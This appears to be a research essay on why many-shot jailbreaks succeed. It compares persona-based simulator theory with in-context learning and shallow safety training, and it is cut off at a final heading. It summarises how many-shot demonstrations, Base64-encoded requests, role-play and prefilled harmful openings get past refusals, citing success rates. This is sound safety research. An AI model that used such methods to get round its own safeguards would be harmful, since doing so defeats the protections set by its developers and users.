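In a 2026 essay, one defender of simulator theory reviewed eight papers of this kind and drew a much stronger conclusion, that together they thoroughly support the theory. Four of the papers came from teams led by the researcher Owain Evans and four from large AI laboratories. Members of Evans's teams had read janus, but the defender argues that they cannot have chosen experiments to suit the theory, because they were not testing it and their findings surprised them. The defender also admits that nobody in the simulator camp ran these experiments first, although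 they could have done so at least a year earlier, and calls the basic idea nearly tautological.

The researchers weren't trying to support the simulator account, which removes one source of bias. But the commenter's complaint was about how freely people can interpret results afterwards, and that problem remains. Most of these experiments also changed the model's weights, so they are evidence about jailbreaks only if examples in the context affect a model in much the same way as examples in training.

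#### Does the division into personas mean anything?

A second difficulty is that very different sets of personas can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model receives two harmful requests in a row. It complies with both 45% of the time, refuses both 45% of the time, and complies with only one 10% of the time, split evenly between the first and the second. These figures could come from two equally likely personas, one that complies with any request about 95% of the time and one that does so about 5% of the time. They could also come from a single persona that complies with the first request half the time and then makes the same choice on the second 90% of the time.

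A third request would distinguish the pair of personas from the single persona. After two compliant answers, the probability of a third is about 94% for the pair and 90% for the single persona. But giving the single persona a longer memory would make the probabilities match again. At the extreme, a theorist could attribute everything a model does to one very changeable persona, and claim 2 would then have no content.

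A mathematical condition removes the ambiguity. Bruno de Finetti proved that if the probability of an endless series of yes/no answers doesn't depend on their order, the series is equivalent to exactly one mixture of sources that each answer independently at a fixed rate. Language models don't satisfy this condition exactly, since the order of examples can change their answers. Even if they did, a fixed rate of saying yes would describe very little of a character.

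Evidence from inside the network is a better reply, because it lets researchers identify a persona separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found a feature inside GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increased emergent misalignment, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Chen and colleagues found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. Training data, system messages and examples in the context can all shift a model along these directions, which partly connects the training experiments to jailbreaks.

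These findings favour claim 2 over an account in which context has no effect on anything resembling character. They also suggest that a list of separate personas is too simple. The traits vary by degree, so the model seems to have something more like a space of possible characters, and weight could shift across that space even if the characters had no natural count. Marks and colleagues warn that the features a model carries over from its original training may be the easiest for current methods to interpret, which would make the persona view look stronger than it is.

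#### Predicting a writer is harder than being one

Another objection, which goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A web page may print the code before the original text. The author already had the text, but a model reading from left to right would have to reverse the function to predict it, and imitating the author's mind would not help it do that.

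Critics of janus take this to mean that much of what happens inside a model can't be simulation of a character. Even a human actor does a lot of thinking that the character doesn't, such as recalling facts about the play's period. A model also contains more knowledge than any person whose writing it was trained on. Models already surpass humans on several tasks, although some readers of the essay had inferred that they never could because they only simulate humans.

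Defenders reply that "simulation" refers to the growing text, with the model as the rule that adds each token, and implies nothing about how the network computes that token. On this reading, the hash example no longer counts against the account, and claim 2 can still describe how behaviour changes with context. But defenders thereby concede that much of the network's computation may have nothing to do with personas. Safety training could then act on that computation too, for instance by teaching the network to recognise dangerous topics whoever is speaking.

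### Claim 3: safety training leaves the other personas intact

According to claim 3, a persona that answers every question survives safety training with its abilities intact. Training makes it very unlikely to speak at the start of a chat, and a jailbreak works by making it likely again. If each demonstration doubled the persona's odds, an attacker would need only ten more demonstrations to offset training that made it a thousand times less likely. Wolf and colleagues have proved a similar but more general theorem, which depends on assumptions about how the personas combine.

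Safety training might instead make all the personas more reluctant to help with crimes, or add a check on dangerous content that applies regardless of which persona is speaking. Demonstrations might then change the persona and still fail to get a harmful answer.

Some evidence suggests that much of the base model's behavior survives safety training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, without the usual chat markers, the model continued the text as if it were part of a data file from a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction inside chat models that separates the assistant from other characters. The corresponding base models have the same direction, so safety training seems to have selected a region that was already there.

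Other results count against the strict form of the claim. In one experiment, the user's message offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it strongly disfavours because the task is harmful, and a coin toss will decide between them. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model continues it. In the example Marks and colleagues describe, the model wrote the outcome that leads to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 variants, whereas the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each outcome about 50%.

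The model was predicting the user's words, so training that had only made the assistant more probable in its own turns should not have affected those predictions. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into other personas. They also report that the model refuses to continue a document that looks like instructions for making a biological weapon, even when the text contains no chat and no assistant. Leakage might explain both results, but it would mean that training had also changed the other personas.

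Comparisons of base and chat models' internals support the same conclusion. Chat models reuse most of their base models' features, but a small number, under 1% in one study, appear only after safety training. These new features often concern refusal. Jailbreaks have to overcome refusal, so even a few such features could make claim 3 wrong in the case that matters most.

Marks and colleagues accept part of this. They judge the view that further training only updates the model's probabilities in light of new evidence "somewhat too strong". In their own theory, training can also teach new abilities, and can refine the assistant as well as select it. A looser version they describe also allows a simple content filter on top of the personas. The most developed statement of the simulator account is therefore compatible with claim 3 but does not require it.

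#### Reinforcement learning and agents

A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning may turn the simulator into an agent. Networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. Whatever pursues victory in those networks cannot be a persona from human text. With enough reinforcement learning, a similar agent might develop in a language model. The assistant would then be either a disguise for that agent or what that agent had become.

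Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to survive. First, safety training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, in which case little new needs to develop. Second, because developers train the model to talk like a helpful, knowledgeable person, adapting an existing persona is an easier way to meet that goal than building an agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. One study they cite found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes through further training, while another found that small models appeared to acquire real skill at chess puzzles.

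They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which training builds a simple switch that chooses between personas. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to portray a liar, or it could switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. Refusal might work similarly. All the personas would then survive, as claim 3 requires, but a jailbreak would have to make the switch select a persona that complies, and there is no reason to expect the switch to respond to demonstrations according to Bayes' rule.

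It is uncertain how far models have moved in this direction. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training, though they offer that as an impression. A commenter on their post expected the distinction between the assistant and the underlying model to break down as reinforcement learning makes the model less like a predictor of text. On that view, claims 2 and 3 could both have been roughly true of Claude 2.0 but describe its successors poorly.

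## Two rival explanations: general in-context learning and the limited reach of safety training

Two other explanations of many-shot jailbreaks do not involve personas. The first is that the model learns to comply from the demonstrations through ordinary in-context learning, as it would learn translation or arithmetic. The second is that the assistant is a trained policy, a rule that turns inputs into replies, and its safety training did not cover contexts so unlike a normal chat. Both could be true, and each agrees with the simulator account on some points.

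### Power laws on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues favour the in-context learning explanation, and they looked for the same curve in harmless tasks. They gave the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six public question sets. These cover trivia (TriviaQA), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), logic problems (LogiQA), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), ambiguous pronouns (Winogrande) and true-or-false claims about well-known people and things (CREAK). On all six, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples. They warn that if the same mechanism produces both curves, it may be hard to block many-shot jailbreaks without damaging useful in-context learning.

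But quite different processes can produce the same shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines many independent attempts by a model at a mathematics problem, or by an attacker at a harmful request. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, but for any single problem it falls exponentially, which is much faster. The power law appears only in the average, because some problems have tiny success rates and come to dominate it. In-context learning plays no part, since nothing carries over from one attempt to the next.

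A defender of the simulator account can argue that the harmless tasks also involve persona induction, though the personas are less striking. A run of correct trivia answers is evidence of a well-informed writer. TruthfulQA measures how often models repeat human falsehoods, which is close to measuring how often they imitate a misinformed person.

That reply is hard to extend to video, where models can evidently learn from examples without a speaker. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits power laws to the error of video models as the number of examples grows. In one case, each doubling of the examples cuts the error by 5.9%, an exponent of about 0.09. The paper's significance test checks only whether the slope differs from zero, so it can show that examples help but not that a power law fits better than other curves.

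### Text gets easier to predict as it goes on

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already reported a curve similar to the many-shot one, in which a model's loss (its average NLL per token) falls as a power law of the token's position in the context. The paper suggests two possible reasons, long-range correlations in language or some general feature of the network and its training, but doesn't choose between them.

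Later results suggest that this pattern comes from the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) finds that loss follows a power law plus a constant across the context in language and across frames in video. In images it does not, and the loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) finds the same form in language models built for long contexts. In its 70-billion-parameter model, doubling the context reduces the loss above the constant by about 30%.

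Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured the exponent in small models they trained from scratch. It was 0.325 on a collection of simple stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia articles, and three network designs gave consistent values for the same text. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the text than on the network. Even for small models, the power law isn't settled, since *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a hyperbolic curve fits their loss by position better.

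A many-shot prompt is long and very repetitive, so some smooth fall in NLL is likely whatever the prompt is about. The fall itself is therefore weak evidence for the simulator account.

The psychopathy results, however, fit badly with treating misbehaviour as just another task. If the text determines the exponent, models of different sizes should share one. In the experiments by Anil and colleagues, they seemed to do so on the harmless tests but not on the psychopathy questions. The larger models may have responded differently to added examples there because they had a more detailed representation of psychopaths, or merely because they were better at interpreting the questions.

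### How attention could produce the curve

These models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a circuit of two heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, a story might introduce Marta Kowalczyk and later mention "Marta" again. For simplicity, this example treats each name as one token. The first head has already added to every token a record of the token before it, so "Kowalczyk" is marked as following "Marta". The second, the induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability that "Kowalczyk" comes next.

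The circuit works even on random tokens, and Olsson and colleagues use repeated random sequences to identify it. They followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed early, at the same point that the models became much better at using context. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed no such jump. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

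Literal copying cannot explain a many-shot jailbreak, because the reply to a new harmful request appears nowhere in the context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) calls such tasks abstractive. In its example, the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, and the model has to supply Cairo. Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads can match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and so handle more abstract patterns.

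In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the heads that produce function vectors matter more than induction heads. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and adding it to a network's activity makes the model do the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt identified the heads that produce these vectors in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, then disabled heads of each type and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads that didn't also produce function vectors reduced it about as much as disabling random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights.

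By contrast, induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token in all but the smallest models, although the difference shrank as models grew. The power laws in text position and in number of examples may therefore come from different mechanisms. If so, the older findings on position are weaker evidence about many-shot jailbreaks than they seem.

Induction heads still play some part in learning from context, though. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance accuracy on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance. Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, so the simpler induction heads may help function-vector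 heads develop.

#### Two toy mechanisms

Anil and colleagues combine these ideas in a simplified three-stage model. Early layers collect a summary of each demonstration at its last token. One attention head in a middle layer then averages the summaries, weighting them equally. The remaining layers compute the answer to the final question from only that question and the average.

A power law can arise from sampling noise. With n randomly chosen demonstrations, the average summary differs from its long-run value by an error whose variance shrinks as 1/n. Over many prompts, errors in opposite directions cancel. But if the success rate curves as the summary changes, an error one way gains more than the opposite error loses, or the reverse, and this leaves a small effect proportional to the variance:

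expected success with n shots ≈ limit + c/n,

where c is a constant that can be positive or negative.

In the other mechanism, the marker at the start of the text draws some attention away from the demonstrations. If it draws as much attention as one demonstration does, its share with n demonstrations is 1/(n + 1), which is 50% with one, 10% with nine and 1% with 99. Its influence on the average therefore also falls roughly as 1/n.

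Both mechanisms give an exponent of 1, so the gap between the NLL and its floor should halve each time the number of shots doubles. The team left testing whether either mechanism operates in a real model to future work. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for the general design. It describes heads in intermediate layers that attend mainly to the last item of each example and whose outputs act as function vectors.

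A fixed exponent of 1 is hard to reconcile with the larger exponents that Anil and colleagues fitted to larger models. The derivation also explains only how fast the success rate approaches its limit. Whether that limit is compliance or refusal depends on what the average summary contains. The algebra would be the same whether the summary represented an instruction to answer every question or an assistant with bad intentions.

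### What would separate a task from a persona

If demonstrations teach only a task, the model should not pick up traits they don't show, whereas adopting a persona would bring such traits along. The model should also learn a combination of habits that no real person has about as quickly as a natural combination of equal complexity. The simulator account implies that it would learn the natural combination faster, because it already has personas that fit. If in-context learning explains many-shot compliance, disabling the attention heads that carry harmless tasks should weaken compliance about as much as it weakens those tasks.

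Arora and colleagues derived their Bayesian formula from earlier work that treats all in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The hypotheses in such a formula can be tasks as easily as characters, so a good fit supports gradual updating, which both accounts accept, but doesn't favor the simulator account over general in-context learning.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, go further than most in explaining jailbreaks without personas. In their view, demonstrations act like a short round of harmful fine-tuning that leaves the stored weights unchanged. They recorded the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at the last token of a harmful request, and plotted them on a map fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless requests. As the number of demonstrations rose from one to two, four, eight and 16, the states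 shifted progressively from the harmful side of the map to the harmless side.

So something inside the model changes step by step, but the case for calling that change fine-tuning is weaker. The derivation is a first-order approximation, and its formula for the internal states averages the effects of the demonstrations instead of adding them up. With a fixed step size, more demonstrations would make the change steadier but not larger.

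The map also doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the requests on its harmful side are the ones the model is about to refuse. When a state crosses to the other side, the model may now represent the request as harmless, which the simulator account gives no reason to expect. It may instead still represent the request as harmful but predict a speaker who will answer anyway.

Chen and colleagues also found that adding one example of a refusal after the request substantially reduced the success of these attacks. They explain that the refusal acts as one large corrective step. Bayesian updating could produce the same result, because an assistant who answers everything would almost never refuse, so one refusal is strong evidence against that persona.

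### Refusals that do not generalise

The limited-reach explanation goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways safety training can fail. NIST's taxonomy uses both. The first, competing objectives, occurs because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does.

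"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" reports tests of GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. The clearest sign of mismatched generalisation, where a model gains an ability that its safety training doesn't cover, came from requests written in Base64, a standard text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them and gave harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. The encoded requests didn't ask the model to play a character, so personas can hardly explain the difference.

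The evidence for competing objectives is thinner. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven requests (22%) when the prompt asked it to open its reply in a willing tone, and to two (6%) when the prompt asked for a neutral greeting.

Every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested failed on Claude v1.3, although the most effective one worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless question inside the same role-plays, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format without judging what the character was likely to say. Wei and colleagues infer that Anthropic had trained the model against role-play, yet at least one of their other methods succeeded for each of the 32 requests. This is consistent with safety training that covers some kinds of attack and misses others.

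Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove either weakness, because the competing aims are built into the training objective and a larger model acquires more abilities that refusals have to cover. Researchers still use both ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by the domains of language that each training stage covers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation further.

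*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) adds a result that is harder for the simulator account to explain. Models that learned from the same kind of text should have similar personas with similar probabilities, so the same prompts should tend to bring out the same bad characters. Vulnerabilities that vary between identically trained models look more like accidents in how refusal generalised. This is weak evidence against the simulator account, because a small difference in the personas' starting probabilities could also decide whether a borderline prompt works.

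The competing-objectives explanation of many-shot jailbreaks is hard to distinguish from the simulator account. After a hundred compliant replies, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, so text prediction conflicts with safety. This restates the simulator account's weakest claim, that output depends on context.

If mismatched generalisation is right and refusals fail because the context is strange, the strangeness should matter more than the content of the demonstrations. The results of Kim and colleagues on Llama models fit this prediction, but those of Zhang and colleagues do not. Mismatched generalisation also gives no particular reason to expect a power law. If refusals stopped at the edge of familiar contexts, one would expect a threshold. Explaining a smooth curve requires the further assumption that refusals fade gradually.

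### A few tokens deep

Safety training can also reach only part of the way into a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat. The model began 96% of its replies with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. The researchers then started the replies of base models, which had no safety training, with such phrases and let the models continue.

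| Base model | Harmful replies, free opening | Harmful replies, refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 2–16% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 1–14% |

The ranges cover five openings. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing how the reply starts.

Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues gave safety-trained and base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When a safety-trained model's reply already began with part of a harmful answer, the chance that the model would continue it rose from near zero to over 50% as that part grew longer.

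Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People rarely write examples in which the assistant starts to give dangerous instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice in recovering from a harmful beginning.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training changes a prediction less when the model already gives the correct token a high probability p, because the push towards that token at the model's output is proportional to 1 − p. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict most of the rest, so nearly all the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

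Their theorem assumes that p approaches 1, but in the two Llama models they measured, p levelled off at around 0.5. Under the 1 − p rule, later tokens would then still get about half the push of a very unlikely opening token. The effect is real but may not be strong enough to explain the whole pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another partial explanation, that early tokens receive a training signal from every later prediction because they influence all of them.

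#### Shallow training and personas

The simulator account can also explain this pattern. Suppose safety training leaves a compliant persona with odds of 1 to 1,000 relative to a refusing one, and the opening words of a harmful answer are 100,000 times more probable from the compliant persona. Once those words are in the context, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the compliant persona. From then on, the safety-trained model predicts nearly what the base model would, so the two differ only at the start. Shallow safety training is therefore no evidence against personas, and it even supports the claim that they survive the training.

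The possibility of deeper safety training is a bigger problem for the strict form of that claim. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This training affected later tokens more than standard safety training does, and the model often resisted common attacks better. If such reversals are as rare in human writing as Qi and colleagues think, the training can't simply have made the model more likely to play a character it already knew. It seems to have taught the model something new, which fits easily with a theory of trained policies.

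*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current safety training as shallow but presents a method in which the model assesses the conversation before committing to a reply. With this method, training affects the whole assessment, most strongly around the decision, and its effect fades once the reply is under way. Shallowness therefore appears to come from the usual training methods, and other methods can avoid it.

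If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, demonstrations need only change how the reply opens, and most of the fall in NLL should come from those tokens. But in the tests with free-text harmful replies, the NLL fell by tens of nats, and raising an opening's probability from one in a million to nearly one would lower it by only about 14. Most of the fall must therefore come from later tokens, where the model could be adapting to a character or just to the writer's style. Breaking the NLL curve down by token would show how much of the fall relates to refusal.

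### Are these descriptions of the same thing?

Researchers often mix the language of personas with the language of pattern continuation. Ackerman and Panickssery say the demonstrations show an "assistant" persona that misbehaves, and in the next sentence they say that the model continues the pattern. Both descriptions can plausibly be right.

One comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy under this penalty is a Bayesian update of the original model. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) presents the result, the new probability of a text x is

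p_new(x) = p_old(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to comply or refuse, refusing earns one more point of reward, and λ is 0.1. The odds of refusal become e^10, about 22,000 to 1. Compliance is rare but still possible, as the simulator account says. A trained policy and a reweighted predictor can therefore be one and the same system.

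This reconciliation is weaker than it seems. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the training early. Any policy that only produces text the original model could have produced fits the formula for some choice of reward, so fitting the formula doesn't establish that training reweights characters. The formula also doesn't determine how a network will behave on prompts absent from its training, which is where the limited-reach explanation locates the failure.

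*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) provides another way to reconcile the accounts, using the cognitive scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes the parts that carry them out. Bayesian models belong to the computational level and induction heads to the implementation level. A model might weigh possible speakers according to Bayes' rule and use attention heads to build something like a function vector that stores the result. Finding the heads would then not refute the simulator account, because the two explanations apply at different levels.

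This seems right for induction heads and function vectors. But the claim that demonstrations teach only a task also competes with the simulator account at the computational level, because inferring a task and inferring a speaker are different problems with different solutions.

The limited-reach explanation concerns where a trained network departs from ideal Bayesian inference, so it doesn't clearly belong to any of the levels. A model could weigh possible speakers roughly as Bayes' rule requires in conversations that resemble its training, and stop doing so after two hundred invented turns.

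## Whether a mixture of characters implies the measured curve

The shape of the many-shot curve can support the simulator account only if the account implies that shape. This can be tested with a mixture model, which treats the language model as a weighted sum of personas whose weights are updated on the context by Bayes' rule. With two personas, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a bad reply stays high for a while and then drops sharply, which is not a power law. Some richer mixtures do produce power laws, but only with extra assumptions that aren't part of the simulator account, so the account is compatible with the measured curve but doesn't imply it.

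### Two personas

Suppose a chat model contains only two personas, one that refuses every harmful request and one that answers every request. The compliant persona has a small prior ρ, so the log odds against it start at L = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). Each demonstration raises the log odds in its favour by β, the evidence per shot. After n demonstrations the log odds against it are L − βn, and the probability of a compliant reply equals that persona's weight, 1/(1 + e^(L − βn)). Taking minus the logarithm gives

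NLL = log(1 + e^(L − βn)).

While βn is well below L, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters, so the NLL is about L − βn, a straight line on linear axes. At n = L/β the two personas are equally likely, and the NLL is log 2, or 0.69. Beyond that point the NLL is about e^(L − βn), so it falls exponentially.

With L = 8, the odds against the compliant persona start at about 3,000 to 1. With β = 0.5, each demonstration multiplies the odds in the persona's favour by about 1.65. The table compares the resulting curve with the power law 8·n^(−0.5).

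| Shots | Two personas (nats) | Power law (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 0.0003 | 1.41 |

The mixture's NLL starts falling later, but by 32 shots it is about 4,000 times lower than the power law's. Changing L and β doesn't remove the mismatch, because a power law has a constant slope of −α on logarithmic axes, while the mixture's slope after the crossover is about −βn, where n is the number of shots, so it doubles whenever n doubles. If the compliant persona sometimes refuses, the mixture curve eventually levels off, but it still isn't straight on the way down.

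### How unlikely the compliant persona would have to be

The formula also has a hidden inconsistency. If the refusing persona never complied, a single demonstration of compliance would rule it out, and β would be infinite. A finite β means the refusing persona sometimes complies too. With β = 0.5 and a compliant persona that always complies, the refusing persona would have to comply 61% of the time, and the NLL would start at about 0.5 nats instead of 8.

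A strict two-persona mixture that starts at 8 nats needs a β of at least 8. Its NLL would stay near 8 until the crossover, then fall to near zero within a demonstration or two. The NLL can fall gradually from a high start only if the model gives each demonstration less weight than Bayes' rule requires or chooses among more than two personas.

However many personas it contains, a Bayesian mixture gives a whole run of bad replies at least ρ times the probability that the compliant persona gives it, where ρ is that persona's prior. If that persona is certain to produce those replies, their NLLs cannot add up to more than log(1/ρ). The power law 8·n^(−0.5) adds up to about 117 nats over the first 64 shots and 245 nats over the first 256. To match it over 256 shots, an always-compliant persona would need a prior below 1 in 10^106.

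The constraint depends heavily on the exponent. For any α up to 1, the total grows without limit as the prompt gets longer, so any prior above zero is eventually too large. For α above 1, the total is finite. With C = 8 and α = 2, it is about 13 nats, which allows a prior of up to 1 in 500,000. That is believable for a persona that safety training has suppressed.

For free-text replies, the limit applies to the NLL above the floor. If replies averaged 10 nats above the floor over 64 shots, the total excess would be 640 nats. Choosing between a few personas with reasonable priors cannot account for that much, though learning the writer's style could.

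### Discounting the evidence

Measured success rates suggest that later demonstrations have less effect. In the deception tests by Anil and colleagues, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies rose from 5.9% to 18% between 16 and 32 shots, a gain of 0.08 in log odds per shot. Between 64 and 128 shots it rose from 37% to 51%, or only 0.009 per shot. A two-persona mixture with a constant β would give equal gains per shot. However, some of the decline may come from combining different requests, since the easiest ones succeed after fewer shots and the harder ones remain.

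Bigelow and colleagues build a declining effect into the mixture. They begin with a rule under which N demonstrations supply evidence in proportion to N, then multiply by a discount of N^(−α), which leaves N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, a hundred demonstrations count as ten. Their full equation is

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

The constant b is the starting log odds in favour of the persona, so it corresponds to −L in the two-persona model. The strength of the evidence is set by γ. The remaining term describes steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. They compute the vector from the difference between the network's average activity on answers that match the persona and on answers that don't. The strength of the addition is m, and the effect per unit of m is a.

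The experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. In each set, "yes" was the persona's answer to half the questions. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and used both positive and negative steering. For each model and question set, they fitted the equation's four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 demonstration counts and 29 steering strengths. They measured how well the equation predicted results at steering strengths left out of the fit.

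| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A crossover point is the number of shots at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

For example, with b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at 16 shots without steering. Steering that adds 4 to the log odds moves it to 4 shots, and steering that subtracts 4 moves it to 36. Successfully predicting such shifts is the study's most impressive result, because it shows that the effects of demonstrations and steering, two very different interventions, roughly add up in log odds.

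Addition in log odds would be expected if steering changed a persona's prior and demonstrations supplied evidence. However, the log odds are the difference between the network's scores for "yes" and "no", so a vector that shifted this difference by a fixed amount would produce the same addition whether or not the network represented anything about who was speaking.

The addition did not hold under very strong steering, when the probability of the persona's answer returned to about 50% even after many demonstrations. In one further model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that beliefs may be linear in only part of a network's internal space, or that their method of finding the vectors fails for some models.

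#### Where the discount comes from

The equation is weaker evidence about the shape of the many-shot curve. Bigelow and colleagues introduce the discount to fit the power law found in earlier experiments, and take its derivation from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). The derivation assumes that the NLL of the Nth example falls as a power law, adds up the NLLs of all N examples, and divides by the total for an ideal Bayesian learner, which is proportional to N. The result is proportional to N^(−α). Nothing about personas determines α, and the equation can't explain the power law, because its derivation assumes one.

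The held-out tests also reveal little about the curve's shape. Every fit included all 25 shot counts and left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time. The equation therefore had to interpolate between steering strengths, but never had to predict the effect of a longer prompt from shorter ones.

The equation doesn't reproduce the power law that its discount came from. Once the log odds are well above zero, it implies an NLL of about e^(−b − γN^(1−α)), which falls more slowly than the two-persona curve but much faster than a power law. With b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5 again, the NLL is 0.69 at 16 shots and 0.0003 at 64, while the power law 8·n^(−0.5) is still 1 at 64 shots.

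High correlations between probabilities can hide this mismatch. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% look almost the same on a scale from 0 to 1, but their NLLs are 0.01 and 0.0001. A fit to probabilities is most informative about the region around the crossover, but the straight line in the psychopathy results extends far into the region where the probability is nearly 1.

The equation also fits a task that involves no persona. In the task with shuffled sentiment labels for financial news, the held-out correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more demonstrations than in the persona tests. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science. This is consistent with Bigelow and colleagues' presentation of the equation as a model of any "concept", but it means that a good fit is not evidence that the model is inferring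 a character.

The correlation was again 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the personas after only a few examples. This agrees with the finding that larger models need fewer demonstrations, but the mixture doesn't explain why. A larger model could have a higher prior for the persona, or each example could shift it further toward the persona.

#### Discounting as ordinary Bayesian inference

A discount can be consistent with Bayes' rule. The alternative to the target persona in this equation is everything else the model might be imitating. The first demonstrations rule out the possibilities that predict them badly. The remaining ones predict the demonstrations nearly as well as the target persona does, so each further demonstration does less to distinguish them from it.

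For any α between 0 and 1, some distribution of alternatives makes the total evidence grow exactly as N^(1−α), so the discount could be the correct response to a particular set of possibilities. To explain the discount this way, researchers would have to measure that distribution separately. Otherwise the distribution is only another way of writing the fitted α.

### Averaging over questions

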